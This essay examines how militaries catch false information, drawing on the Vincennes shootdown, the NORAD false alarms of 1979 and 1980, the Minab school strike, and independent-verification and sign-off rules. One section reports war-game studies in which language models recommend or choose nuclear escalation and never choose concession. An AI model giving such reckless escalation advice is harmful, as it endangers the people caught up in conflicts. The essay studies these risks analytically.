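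Experiments on individuals can miss habits that belong to a whole organization. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a combination of machine and human failures, and say that an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed. An operator who follows this practice may have no personal bias towards the machine. Kahn and colleagues make the same point about orders to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Teaching operators to be skeptical would do little to counter such an order.

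### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had been fighting Iranian speedboats. Its captain, Will Rogers III, believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack and ordered two missiles fired. The *Vincennes* had Aegis, an advanced network of radars and computers for air defense.

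Aegis had the right data about the airliner. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* reports that the ship's computer records showed the plane climbing and flying much more slowly than the crew thought. According to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, the plane was also transmitting only a type of transponder signal that civil aircraft use. But the large screens that Rogers was probably watching did not show speed or altitude, so he depended on his crew for both.

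Rogers did ask for an update, and the answer made things worse. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the computer gave each aircraft a track number. The *Vincennes* had been following the airliner as 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had it as 4131. The computer matched the two tracks as one aircraft and kept 4131. It then gave 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the Navy jet, but the airliner was climbing at about 360 knots.

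Carlson, the commander of the *Sides*, had correctly concluded that the aircraft was a civilian airliner, because it was climbing gradually and giving off none of the electronic emissions of an F-14. He kept this to himself because he assumed that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* better information than he had.

Aegis held data that pointed to an airliner, but people had to find and interpret it, and the reassigned number led them to an accurate reading for the wrong aircraft. Kahn and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they use the case as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected this. Carlson's silence is a clearer case of automation bias, since he trusted a machine whose display he could not see and so set aside good evidence.

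The Navy's investigation mostly blamed the crew. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaked findings that sailors under the pressure of combat had misread the radar data and passed faulty information to the captain. This explanation is fair but incomplete, because reusing a track number during the fight made such a mistake much easier.

Rogers approved the shot that destroyed the airliner, even though he had full authority to refuse and tried to check the information. The crew already believed a fighter was attacking, the aircraft had not answered several radio warnings, and there was little time. A rule requiring the captain to ask for the latest data before firing would not have helped, because Rogers did ask. To catch the error, someone had to notice that the answer was about a different aircraft from the one he was asking about.

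The shooting showed how another state can mistake an error for an intentional attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Iran accused the United States of shooting down the plane deliberately. The U.S. government denied this, apologized and offered compensation to the victims' families. The shooting happened during a limited conflict and did not start a wider war.

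### Language models in simulated crises

A language model can also recommend what to do, and researchers have used war games to find out what it would choose. The model plays a leader in some games and an adviser in others.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models each run simulated countries through a 14-day crisis, with 27 possible actions ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five were prone to sudden escalation, even to nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human feedback, was the worst. However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare.

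*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the decisions of 107 national security experts in a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China with those of players simulated by language models. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario affected their choices. Both studies used models that are now very old.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear signals, such as raising the alert level of their forces. Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer: Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it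 twice because the game randomly replaced some moves with more aggressive ones to simulate accidents.

No model ever chose any of the eight moves that ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. At most, they reduced their level of violence. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline but in every game with one. Only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other details of those scenarios may also have contributed.

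These figures are alarming, but Payne had no human players to compare them with. Every game had a winner, and some scenarios involved the survival of a regime or fear of a first strike. People playing for points might also use nuclear weapons more readily than real leaders, who have not used them since 1945. The simulated accidents are more relevant to inadvertent escalation. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one, so its opponent saw an aggressive act and had to guess whether it was deliberate. A government whose ship was boarded by mistake would have the same problem.

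Models that give advice have produced much less extreme results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. Each model answered each version of a question five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. On the escalation questions, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and actually using them in under 2%.

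GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the difference in results. Payne counted a whole game as nuclear if a model used a nuclear weapon at any point, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, with no opponent to lose to. A model's results in one test are therefore a poor guide to the advice it would give a particular headquarters.

The advice was also unstable. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, a gap that may partly reflect real differences in nuclear policy. The language a model reasons in can also affect its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models advised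 an invented country on the last move of a crisis whose first nine rounds were fixed. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

An officer who asked the same question several times might notice that the answers varied and start to doubt them. But consistent answers are not necessarily good advice. Gemini was the most consistent model on the escalation questions and also recommended nuclear use most often. The choices given to the models also did not include getting more information before acting, an important option when a report is doubtful.

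None of these war games had a person decide whether to follow a model's advice, and Jensen and colleagues list this as future work. The games are evidence that a model may give reckless advice, but not that anyone would take it. Leaders usually have their own views on whether to threaten another country, so they may find a reckless recommendation easier to resist than a false factual claim.

### How many mistakes people need to catch

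People also make mistakes without machines, so supporters of military AI can argue that the total number of errors matters most. On the *Vincennes*, the computer's data were more accurate than the crew's beliefs. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, AI advice did roughly as much harm as good among participants who had done badly in practice and knew little about AI, because only about half of their relevant changes of answer were improvements. Among those who knew most about AI, nearly 70% were improvements. The labels in the Australian scenes made no significant difference. This evidence gives limited support to the claim that AI reduces error, and it comes from spotting aircraft and battlefield targets, not from judging intelligence reports or warnings of attack.

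How many errors people need to catch depends on how many the machine makes. In an invented example, a headquarters without AI produces 100 alarming reports a year, 10 of them false, and reviewers catch eight of the 10, so two get through. If AI reduces the share of false reports to 4% and the headquarters still produces 100, reviewers need to catch only two of the four to do as well as before. But if the headquarters uses AI to produce 1,000 reports at the same 4% rate, 40 will be false, and reviewers will have to catch 38 of them, or 95%, to let only two through. If they still caught 80%, eight would get through, four times as many as before, even though a smaller share of the reports was false.

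If F false reports a year got through before AI, and the staff with AI produces E a year, reviewers must catch at least a share 1 − F/E of them to keep the danger from rising. If E is no larger than F, they don't need to catch any. The best argument for AI in this role is that a very accurate system could be safer than the old staff even if its users approved everything.

Armies are unlikely to keep the number of reports the same, though, because much of AI's appeal is that it lets them do more with fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used an AI system called Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Reviewers will probably also catch absurd errors more often than plausible ones, so the false reports that get through would be the ones most likely to convince a commander.

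Even poor reviewers may be worth having, depending on the harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 reports are false, and that reviewers catch 40% of these but also wrongly reject 10% of the true ones. They stop 20 false reports and 95 true ones. Their work is worthwhile if acting on a false report does, on average, at least five times as much harm as failing to act on a true one. This could easily be the case for boarding a foreign ship, because holding back usually means a delay or a missed cargo, while going ahead could lead to fighting with another state. Rejecting a true warning of nuclear attack could be catastrophic, unless the country could still retaliate after being hit.

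## Checking the information before anyone acts on it

Reviewers are more likely to catch a false report if they have something to compare it with. The five main ways of checking a report each find different errors.

### Five checks and what they find

*Labelling* means marking text that AI wrote or helped to write. A label only warns readers to be careful, but people often don't notice AI unless someone points it out. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a survey in which 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features but only 64% realized they had.

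*Source tracing* means linking each claim to the intercepted message, photograph or document behind it, so that a reader can open the original. It is good at exposing invented answers, which have no source. However, a chatbot can also cite a real document that does not support the claim, so somebody has to read the document, not just confirm that it exists. Many people will not do this, and the research on "cognitive surrender" also found that users of language models spent less and less time scrutinizing the results, according to Defense One (2026).

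*Stating confidence* means telling the reader both how likely a claim is and how good the evidence for it is, since neither determines the other. For example, an analyst may have excellent evidence that a ship has only a 50% chance of carrying weapons, or may put the chance at 90% because of a single rumor. A chatbot can produce the words "high confidence" without any evidence, so the estimate should come from a person who has looked at the sources or from a record of how often the tool has been right.

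*Checking the age of data* means finding out when somebody last observed what the data describes. The date on a report doesn't show this, because a report written this morning may rely on a photograph taken seven years ago.

All four checks can miss an error in a recent and properly cited document. Finding one takes *independent corroboration* by a source with separate data, sensors and software, which is usually the slowest and most expensive check. If the Chinese ship's manifest was misleading, for example, officials would have needed photographs of the ship being loaded or an informant at the port to discover this.

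### How much a second source adds

Suppose that one ship in 100,000 carries weapon parts, and a tool flags 99% of the ships that carry them and 1% of the ships that don't. A flagged ship has only about a 0.1% chance of carrying weapon parts, though most people would guess that it probably does. Ships without weapon parts are so much more common that the 1% flagged by mistake far outnumber the ships that carry them.

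Out of 10 million ships, 100 carry weapon parts. The table shows how many ships remain under suspicion after one, two or three independent sources, each as accurate as the tool, have flagged them.

| Sources that flag the ship | Ships with weapon parts | Ships without | Chance that a flagged ship has them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 99,999 | about 0.1% |
| Two | 98 | 1,000 | about 9% |
| Three | 97 | 10 | about 91% |

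Each flag multiplies the odds that the ship is guilty by 99, because a guilty ship is 99 times as likely as an innocent one to be flagged. After *n* flags, the odds are 99ⁿ to 99,999.

This works only if the sources make unrelated mistakes, so that an innocent ship wrongly flagged by one source is no more likely than any other innocent ship to be wrongly flagged by the next. A second report that the same model writes from the same data will flag the same 99 guilty ships and the same 99,999 innocent ones, so the chance that a flagged ship is guilty will stay at 0.1%, however differently the model words the report. Even if the second source repeats only a tenth of the first source's false alarms, perhaps because both use the same shipping database, a ship flagged by both has about a 1% chance of being guilty instead of 9%.

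The answer also depends heavily on how common guilty ships are among those being checked. If an informant has identified a smuggling network and one in 100 of its ships carries weapon parts, a single flag raises the chance to 50% and a second one to 99%. So a flag on a ship that was already under suspicion means much more than a flag from a search of every ship at sea. AI makes it easy to search every ship, which is useful, but the search will produce many false alarms unless the tool is extraordinarily accurate. Nobody knows the true rates for weapons cargoes, so an officer could not calculate a real probability this way, but could still ask how many innocent ships would have looked just as suspicious.

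Intelligence agencies were mistakenly counting reports instead of sources long before they had chatbots. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence had nearly 100 reports from a single Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. He later admitted he had made them up. The agencies had a few other sources, but they had already identified one of these as a fabricator. AI could make one source look like several much faster. If an analyst includes a chatbot's false claim in a report and the report goes into a shared database, a colleague's chatbot could find it there and attribute the claim to military intelligence.

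### Two kinds of sensor for a nuclear warning

The United States checks missile warnings using a principle called *dual phenomenology*. Two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics must agree before officers treat an attack as confirmed. Satellites look for infrared radiation from a rocket's hot exhaust soon after launch. Ground radars bounce radio waves off missiles or warheads that have risen above the horizon.

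A natural event that causes a false alarm in a warning satellite will rarely cause one in a radar, and vice versa. Sunlight on clouds, the probable cause of Petrov's alarm, returns no radar echo. In October 1960, a new American radar in Greenland detected echoes from the rising moon, and its computer reported a missile attack. The moon produces no rocket exhaust for a satellite to detect.

Following this principle takes time, because radar detects a missile later than a satellite does, and a nuclear alert allows only minutes. It also cannot establish what a missile is for, since both sensors would correctly detect a space rocket or a test launch. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) makes a similar point about AI, which may be good at detecting launches but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether one is a threat.

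Agahi describes several ways AI could make warnings more reliable. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other software could compare the infrared signal from a suspected launch with those from past launches, or detect that a sensor was behaving oddly. These are sensible uses, especially the last. But the Pentagon also wants AI that combines data from satellites, radars and other sources, and this could weaken the principle. If one program interprets both the infrared and the radar data, an error in that program could make the two appear to agree, and officers would no longer receive independent answers even though the sensors were still independent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because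 they share a weakness.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Something like this happened twice at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that runs missile warning, because its sensors fed a shared computer system.

On 9 November 1979, a scenario written for tests and training somehow got into the live US missile warning system. Screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack, which looked realistic because the scenario was made for training and testing. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon's command center, at its backup site and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

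Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, and none of them had detected a missile. NORAD concluded within about six minutes that there was no attack. By then missile crews had received a preliminary warning, and about ten fighters had taken off, along with the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war. The president was not aboard. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, later complained to President Carter about the danger of such errors. NORAD afterwards built a separate testing facility so that staff no longer had to run test software on the computers that gave real warnings.

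In the early hours of 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines, and seconds later many more. The screens cleared and then showed an attack by land-based missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in Hawaii. But NORAD's staff saw no attack, and the sensor stations had again detected nothing. The Pentagon's screens did not match Strategic Air Command's, and the numbers kept changing in ways that made no military sense.

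The cause was a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar. NORAD constantly sent its command centers test messages formatted as attack reports, with the number of missiles given as zero. The chip sometimes replaced a zero with a two. Three days later, while engineers were trying to reproduce the fault, it happened again and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. NORAD then changed the test messages so they no longer resembled attack reports, and added codes that showed whether a message had been corrupted in transit.

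Both errors entered the system after the sensors, so the sensors' independence did not keep false attacks off the screens. It did help once people bypassed the screens and asked the stations what they had detected. In 1979 four command centers appeared to confirm one another, but all four were showing the output of the same computer. In 1980 the centers disagreed, which was one of the best clues that the attack was not real. An AI system that gave every headquarters the same clear picture would remove that clue, so officers would need a way to reach the original sensor data without going through the AI.

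Neither alarm came very close to causing a nuclear launch, since officers consulted the sensors within minutes and no one seems to have recommended a strike. The most alarming story about the period is in the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reportedly received a call at night about 220 Soviet missiles, then another that raised the number to 2,200. He was about to wake the president when a third call reported that the other warning systems showed nothing. Historians are unsure which of the false alarms this was. If the story is accurate, the independent check arrived with only about a minute to spare.

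### A school in an old database

Tracing a warning to its source worked in 1979 and 1980 because the sensors were right. The source itself was wrong when American missiles hit a primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, though not as a final count.

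The building had once belonged to an Iranian naval facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, which found that an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in 2019. But the analyst used a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several more times without updating the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. The New York Times reported that the imagery of the site was seven years old.

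Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on targets was outdated. Press TV is Iranian state media, so its wording deserves some caution. The two accounts can both be true, since commanders may have seen a general warning that an entry was old without seeing the note about what had changed. Linking the databases would have been only a partial remedy, because it would have delivered the note but would not have stopped anyone from overriding a warning.

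AI contributed to the strike but did not create the original error. The US military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, which included Anthropic's Claude model. Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by EconoTimes, said military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day. They also said some Central Command staff trusted the system's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the strike, and the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon had still not published its investigation in late October, so this account relies on anonymous sources.

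Staff working by hand from the same database could have made the same mistake, but they would have gone through fewer targets and might have looked longer at each one. American doctrine includes target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it was unclear whether anyone had carried it out. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

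Central Command, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office have since made dozens of changes to the system. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also relays Bloomberg's reporting, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also uses more public information and has tightened its rules for refreshing old targets. This is real progress, because public maps are fairly independent of military databases and can show a school where a database lists a naval base. However, Maven cannot correct the official databases. Until a person corrects an old entry, the next program that reads the database will still get it.

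The Minab strike was a choice of target within a war, but an outdated record can also draw another state into a war. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply agency but got its location wrong. They checked the target against databases of sites they were not supposed to bomb, but those still listed the embassy at its old address, so several checks wrongly cleared the target. China refused to believe that the bombing was an accident, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings.

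### What intelligence analysts already have to do

Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose current version dates from 2015, requires American intelligence analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. They must also explain their uncertainty, separate information from their own assumptions, and consider alternative explanations. The directive assigns percentages to words, so that "likely" means 55% to 80% and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. Analysts may not state their confidence in a judgment and the likelihood of an event in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. A companion directive, 206, requires them to cite their sources.

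These rules cover source tracing and stated confidence quite well. They arguably also require an analyst to disclose using a chatbot, because asking one what a ship is carrying is a method of analysis. But the 2015 text does not mention AI, and an analyst might see the chatbot as a writing aid, like a spellchecker. The rules also cannot guarantee that corroboration is independent, since an analyst may cite five reports without knowing that they are all based on the same one.

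A White House framework from October 2024 forbade national security agencies to distribute intelligence analysis based *solely* on AI output without a warning that would let readers recognize this. The word "solely" leaves a large gap. In the ship episode, a person chose the question, supplied information about the manifest and sent out the report, so the analyst could have argued that the report did not rest on AI alone. A better rule would require a warning for any AI-generated claim that no person has confirmed, however much of the surrounding text a person wrote.

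Schuler notes that the Pentagon's own principles require military AI to be "traceable". This requirement mainly concerns how engineers design and document a system, rather than whether users can trace a claim to its source. A chatbot with excellent documentation could still give an officer no way to find the basis for one sentence about a cargo.

CNN found that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output. They can have many rules and still lack an agreed procedure for someone who receives a claim from another organization's chatbot. A commander in the Middle East may not know what checks a report from the Pacific has been through. A common standard could require that, before anyone uses force on the basis of a claim, a named person must have opened the original source, recorded the date of the last observation, and either found independent corroboration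 or stated that there was none. Organizations could still use different software.

Someone also has to check that two sources really are independent. An officer in a crisis can't take apart two intelligence systems to see whether they use the same model. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* proposes extending fail-safe reviews, which are periodic independent examinations of the safety of nuclear weapons and related systems, to cover AI. Such a review could map where AI enters the intelligence and warning systems and identify in advance which apparently separate sources share data or software. This seems a sensible use of a review, though its findings would soon go out of date if commands kept changing their tools.

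### Whether checking defeats the purpose of AI

Armed forces adopt AI largely because it is fast, so an obvious objection to careful checking is that it gives up this advantage. American officials say they must not fall behind in case they have to fight China. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" when he announced the Pentagon's AI strategy, and a new verification procedure could look like such a barrier.

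Speed has military value. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, credits closely synchronized intelligence with making possible the April rescue of an F-15 pilot from behind enemy lines. But nobody could verify by hand all the information operators now use. An intelligence official told the same outlet that it comes from dozens or even thousands of data sources, in a picture that updates every 15 minutes.

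A military could reserve the full set of checks for the few AI-generated claims that become a reason to use force against another state. The time AI saves elsewhere would easily make up for the time these checks take. If a chatbot cuts a day's work on a report to ten minutes, an analyst who then spends two hours checking the sources still finishes much sooner than before. In the ship episode, officials found time to examine the report even after aircraft had taken off.

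The objection is stronger when the number of decisions rises along with the speed. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to Military Times, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners can check many targets at once and can start long before a war, so this doesn't mean each target got only 86 seconds. But checking at that scale takes many trained people. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people for the jobs. He also said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Both statements are reasonable, and together they imply that a military is choosing to verify less if it buys faster AI without hiring more people to check the output.

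AI can do part of the checking. Some targeting experts want software to compare target lists automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Such a tool might have flagged the school in Minab within seconds. It works best when it looks for evidence against a claim in data the claim was not based on. Asking the same chatbot whether its first answer was correct would be faster, but the second answer would add little because it comes from the same model.

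### When an adversary supplies the error

A government, or a group that wants two governments to fight, could also deliberately plant false information. A US counterintelligence official told Defense One that AI has made deception "scalable", with cloned voices and fake identities good enough to fool people who know the real person. Bradley said his staff had played tricks on him with AI and that an outsider probably couldn't have told the difference. He also expects AI agents to try to get into military databases and alter them. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) reports an estimate by Hany Farid, a leading expert on manipulated images, that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake.

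Agreement between sources is weaker evidence when an adversary may be practising deception, because a competent deceiver will try to fool several sources at once. Suppose that in the example above an adversary frames 100 innocent ships, as many as really carry weapon parts, by forging their manifests, planting messages for the eavesdroppers and posting faked photographs from the port. All three sources would flag all 100. A ship flagged by all three would then have about a 47% chance of carrying weapon parts, down from 91%. Adding sources that the adversary could also fool would never raise that chance much above half.

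A second source is a better check if the same adversary could not have manipulated it. A photograph from a country's own satellite is harder to fake than one on social media, and an inspection is harder still. The new emphasis on public information in targeting gives analysts a view outside their own databases, but anyone can edit much of that information, and an adversary might use it to make a school look like a base or the reverse.

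Too much suspicion is also dangerous. If officers come to think that anything might be fake, they may dismiss a real warning or accept whatever fits their existing beliefs. Labelling won't help much here, since a forger will leave the label off. Tracing where a document came from and checking its facts against what others know remain useful, because neither depends on spotting the forgery by eye.

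Checking information can be surprisingly easy. Before the invasion of Iraq, the United States and Britain cited a supposed Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Africa. When the International Atomic Energy Agency finally received documents describing a sale by Niger, its experts soon found that they were crude forgeries. One carried the name of a minister who had left office years before. The agency announced this on 7 March 2003. The invasion still began less than two weeks later, because the governments that had decided on it had other reasons for war and troops already in place.

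## Requiring more than one person to agree

An officer who doubts a report can stop an operation only if the rules give that officer a say. Requiring several people to agree gives more people a say and prevents one mistaken or overconfident person from going ahead alone. Four arrangements do this, and they stop different errors.

Under the two-person rule, it takes two people to carry out an order. A state can also require two people to give the order, such as a president and a defense secretary. It can have someone outside the chain of command review the case for acting, or give subordinates a right, and sometimes a duty, to refuse. In the case of the Chinese ship, requiring two people to carry out the order would have made no difference, since a boarding party has many members anyway. A second commander or an outside reviewer might have asked where the claim about the cargo came from. A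 sailor with a right to refuse would have had no reason to use it, because the sailor would probably have heard only what the report said.

### Two keys and one president

The crews of American land-based nuclear missiles follow the two-person rule in its strictest form. When a coded order reaches the two officers in a launch control center, they check that it is genuine and take two keys from a locked safe, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. A separate code enables the missile, which a code controller quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button* compares to cocking a pistol. To fire it, the officers must turn a key and three switches at the same moment. This counts as one vote, and a launch takes votes from two crews. At Delta One, a Cold War control center in South Dakota, the launch switches were 12 feet apart so that one person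 could not turn both. The second vote could also come from an airborne command post, according to the National Park Service, which now looks after the site.

The Air Force says the two-man rule is meant to stop a lone individual from performing "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" (quoted in The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*). The rule is a good defense against a rogue or confused officer. But the crews check only whether the order is genuine. A president who believed a false warning would send a genuine order, and all four officers could start a nuclear war by mistake while following the rules.

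The rule does not bind the president, because it covers carrying out an order and the president gives it. The Congressional Research Service, which provides analysis to the US Congress, explains that the president needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear launch, and that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. The president reads out codes from a card nicknamed the "biscuit", which only prove the president's identity. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, would join a conference to authenticate the order and ensure the president was "fully informed", but the chairman is outside the chain of command and cannot block the order.

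The US president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons began as a safeguard. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it to NSC-30, a 1948 policy paper that reserved the decision on atomic weapons for the president. Truman wanted to limit what generals could do, as Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* Sole authority also makes it easier to respond quickly. If Russian missiles were on their way, the president might have less than 10 minutes to decide, and a second person who was undecided or out of reach could prevent any response in that time.

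This argument is reasonable for responding to an attack, but it hardly applies to a decision to use nuclear weapons first, which could allow days for consultation. Even after a warning of attack, a president could wait and retaliate with the forces that survived, though this would mean accepting nuclear explosions on American soil if the warning was true.

Officers have a limited duty to refuse orders. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, which operates the nuclear forces, has written that they must follow orders "provided they are legal and have come from competent authority". The Congressional Research Service thinks that doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultations and a changed order than to a refusal. A false warning might not raise such doubts, because retaliation would look lawful if everyone believed the attack was real.

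### What a third reviewer adds

Requiring every reviewer to approve an operation can greatly reduce the chance of acting on a false report, if their mistakes are unrelated. In that case, if each reviewer misses a false report 20% of the time, two will both miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and three will all miss it 0.8% of the time.

Reviewers often make the same mistakes because they read the same document, had the same training and may consult the same software. Suppose that each reviewer misses 20% of false reports, and that 30% of those misses have a shared cause that affects every reviewer. Out of 1,000 false reports, 60 will then get past all the reviewers, however many there are. Each reviewer will also miss 140 of the other 940 for unrelated reasons, but three reviewers will all miss only about three of these. About 63 false reports will therefore get past three reviewers, nearly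 eight times the 8 that would if their mistakes were all unrelated.

In general, if each reviewer misses a share *m* of false reports, and a share *s* of those misses has a shared cause, then *n* reviewers will all miss a share

*sm* + (1 − *sm*)*q*ⁿ, where *q* = *m*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *sm*).

Adding reviewers reduces only the second term. The table also shows how extra sign-offs raise the chance that a true report is rejected, assuming that each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of true reports, independently of the others.

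| Reviewers who must all approve | False reports approved, if misses are unrelated | False reports approved, if 30% of misses have a shared cause | True reports blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Two | 4% | 8.1% | 9.8% |
| Three | 0.8% | 6.3% | 14.3% |
| Five | 0.03% | 6.0% | 22.6% |

When some of the reviewers' misses have a shared cause, going from three reviewers to five stops hardly any more false reports but blocks many more true ones. Removing shared causes helps much more than adding reviewers. If only 10% of misses had a shared cause, two reviewers would let through 5.3% of false reports, a lower rate than any number of reviewers could achieve if 30% of misses had one.

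A military could also let the majority decide. If reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, requiring two of three reviewers to approve would let through about 10% of false reports but block fewer than 1% of true ones. Unanimity makes more sense for boarding a foreign ship, where holding back usually does little harm. A majority might be better for a warning that forces are about to come under attack, when rejecting a true report could get people killed.

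Engineers call this a beta-factor model and use it to estimate how often backup equipment fails along with the equipment it is supposed to replace. In this crude model, a shared cause deceives either every reviewer or none, whereas a well-written false report might deceive only most of them. The model also leaves out differences in skill between reviewers and the possibility that people become less careful when others are checking too. The percentages are illustrative and were not measured.

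The Chinese ship is close to the worst case for this safeguard. If three more officers had read only the analyst's report, the same false sentence would have misled all of them, and three signatures would have been little better than one. AI could make this problem more common. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which reliance on shared models reduces the differences in thinking that let people notice what the models miss. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all ask the same chatbot whether a report is sound, their three approvals may all depend on the chatbot's opinion.

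### Sagan's case against extra guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts testifying to Congress called for more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, responded in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might make the sites less secure. One of the new guards could be a traitor who helps attackers get past the others. Guards may also assume somebody else is keeping watch, and an organization that feels well protected may take greater risks.

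A traitor is less dangerous among people who approve military action than among armed guards. Any armed guard can do harm alone, but an extra person whose approval is required can only block an action. The other two problems apply just as much to people who approve military action.

A second opinion can fail, as it did in April 1994, when two American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones and asked the other pilot to confirm. The second pilot's reply meant only that he could see two helicopters, but the leader took it as agreement. Controllers in an American radar aircraft had tracked the helicopters earlier but did not intervene. Several people could have stopped the attack, but each may have thought that someone else had identified the helicopters.

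Greater risk-taking can cancel out the benefit of extra reviewers. In an invented example, an office with one reviewer produces 10 false reports a year, of which two get through. The office adds two more reviewers, and its analysts, knowing that three people will check their work, start sending up weaker reports, including 40 false ones a year. If the reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, fewer than one false report a year would get through. If 30% of misses had a shared cause, about 2.5 would get through, more than with one reviewer.

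Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tested Sagan's argument with a computer simulation that added more and more guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about shared errors. A simulation can show that the reasoning is consistent, but not how often real guards or officers behave this way. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist, published a reply to Sagan titled *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). The right question about sign-offs is also how many are needed. Sagan's argument is a good reason not to keep adding signatures, but it isn't a reason to return to a single one, particularly if the second reviewer uses different information.

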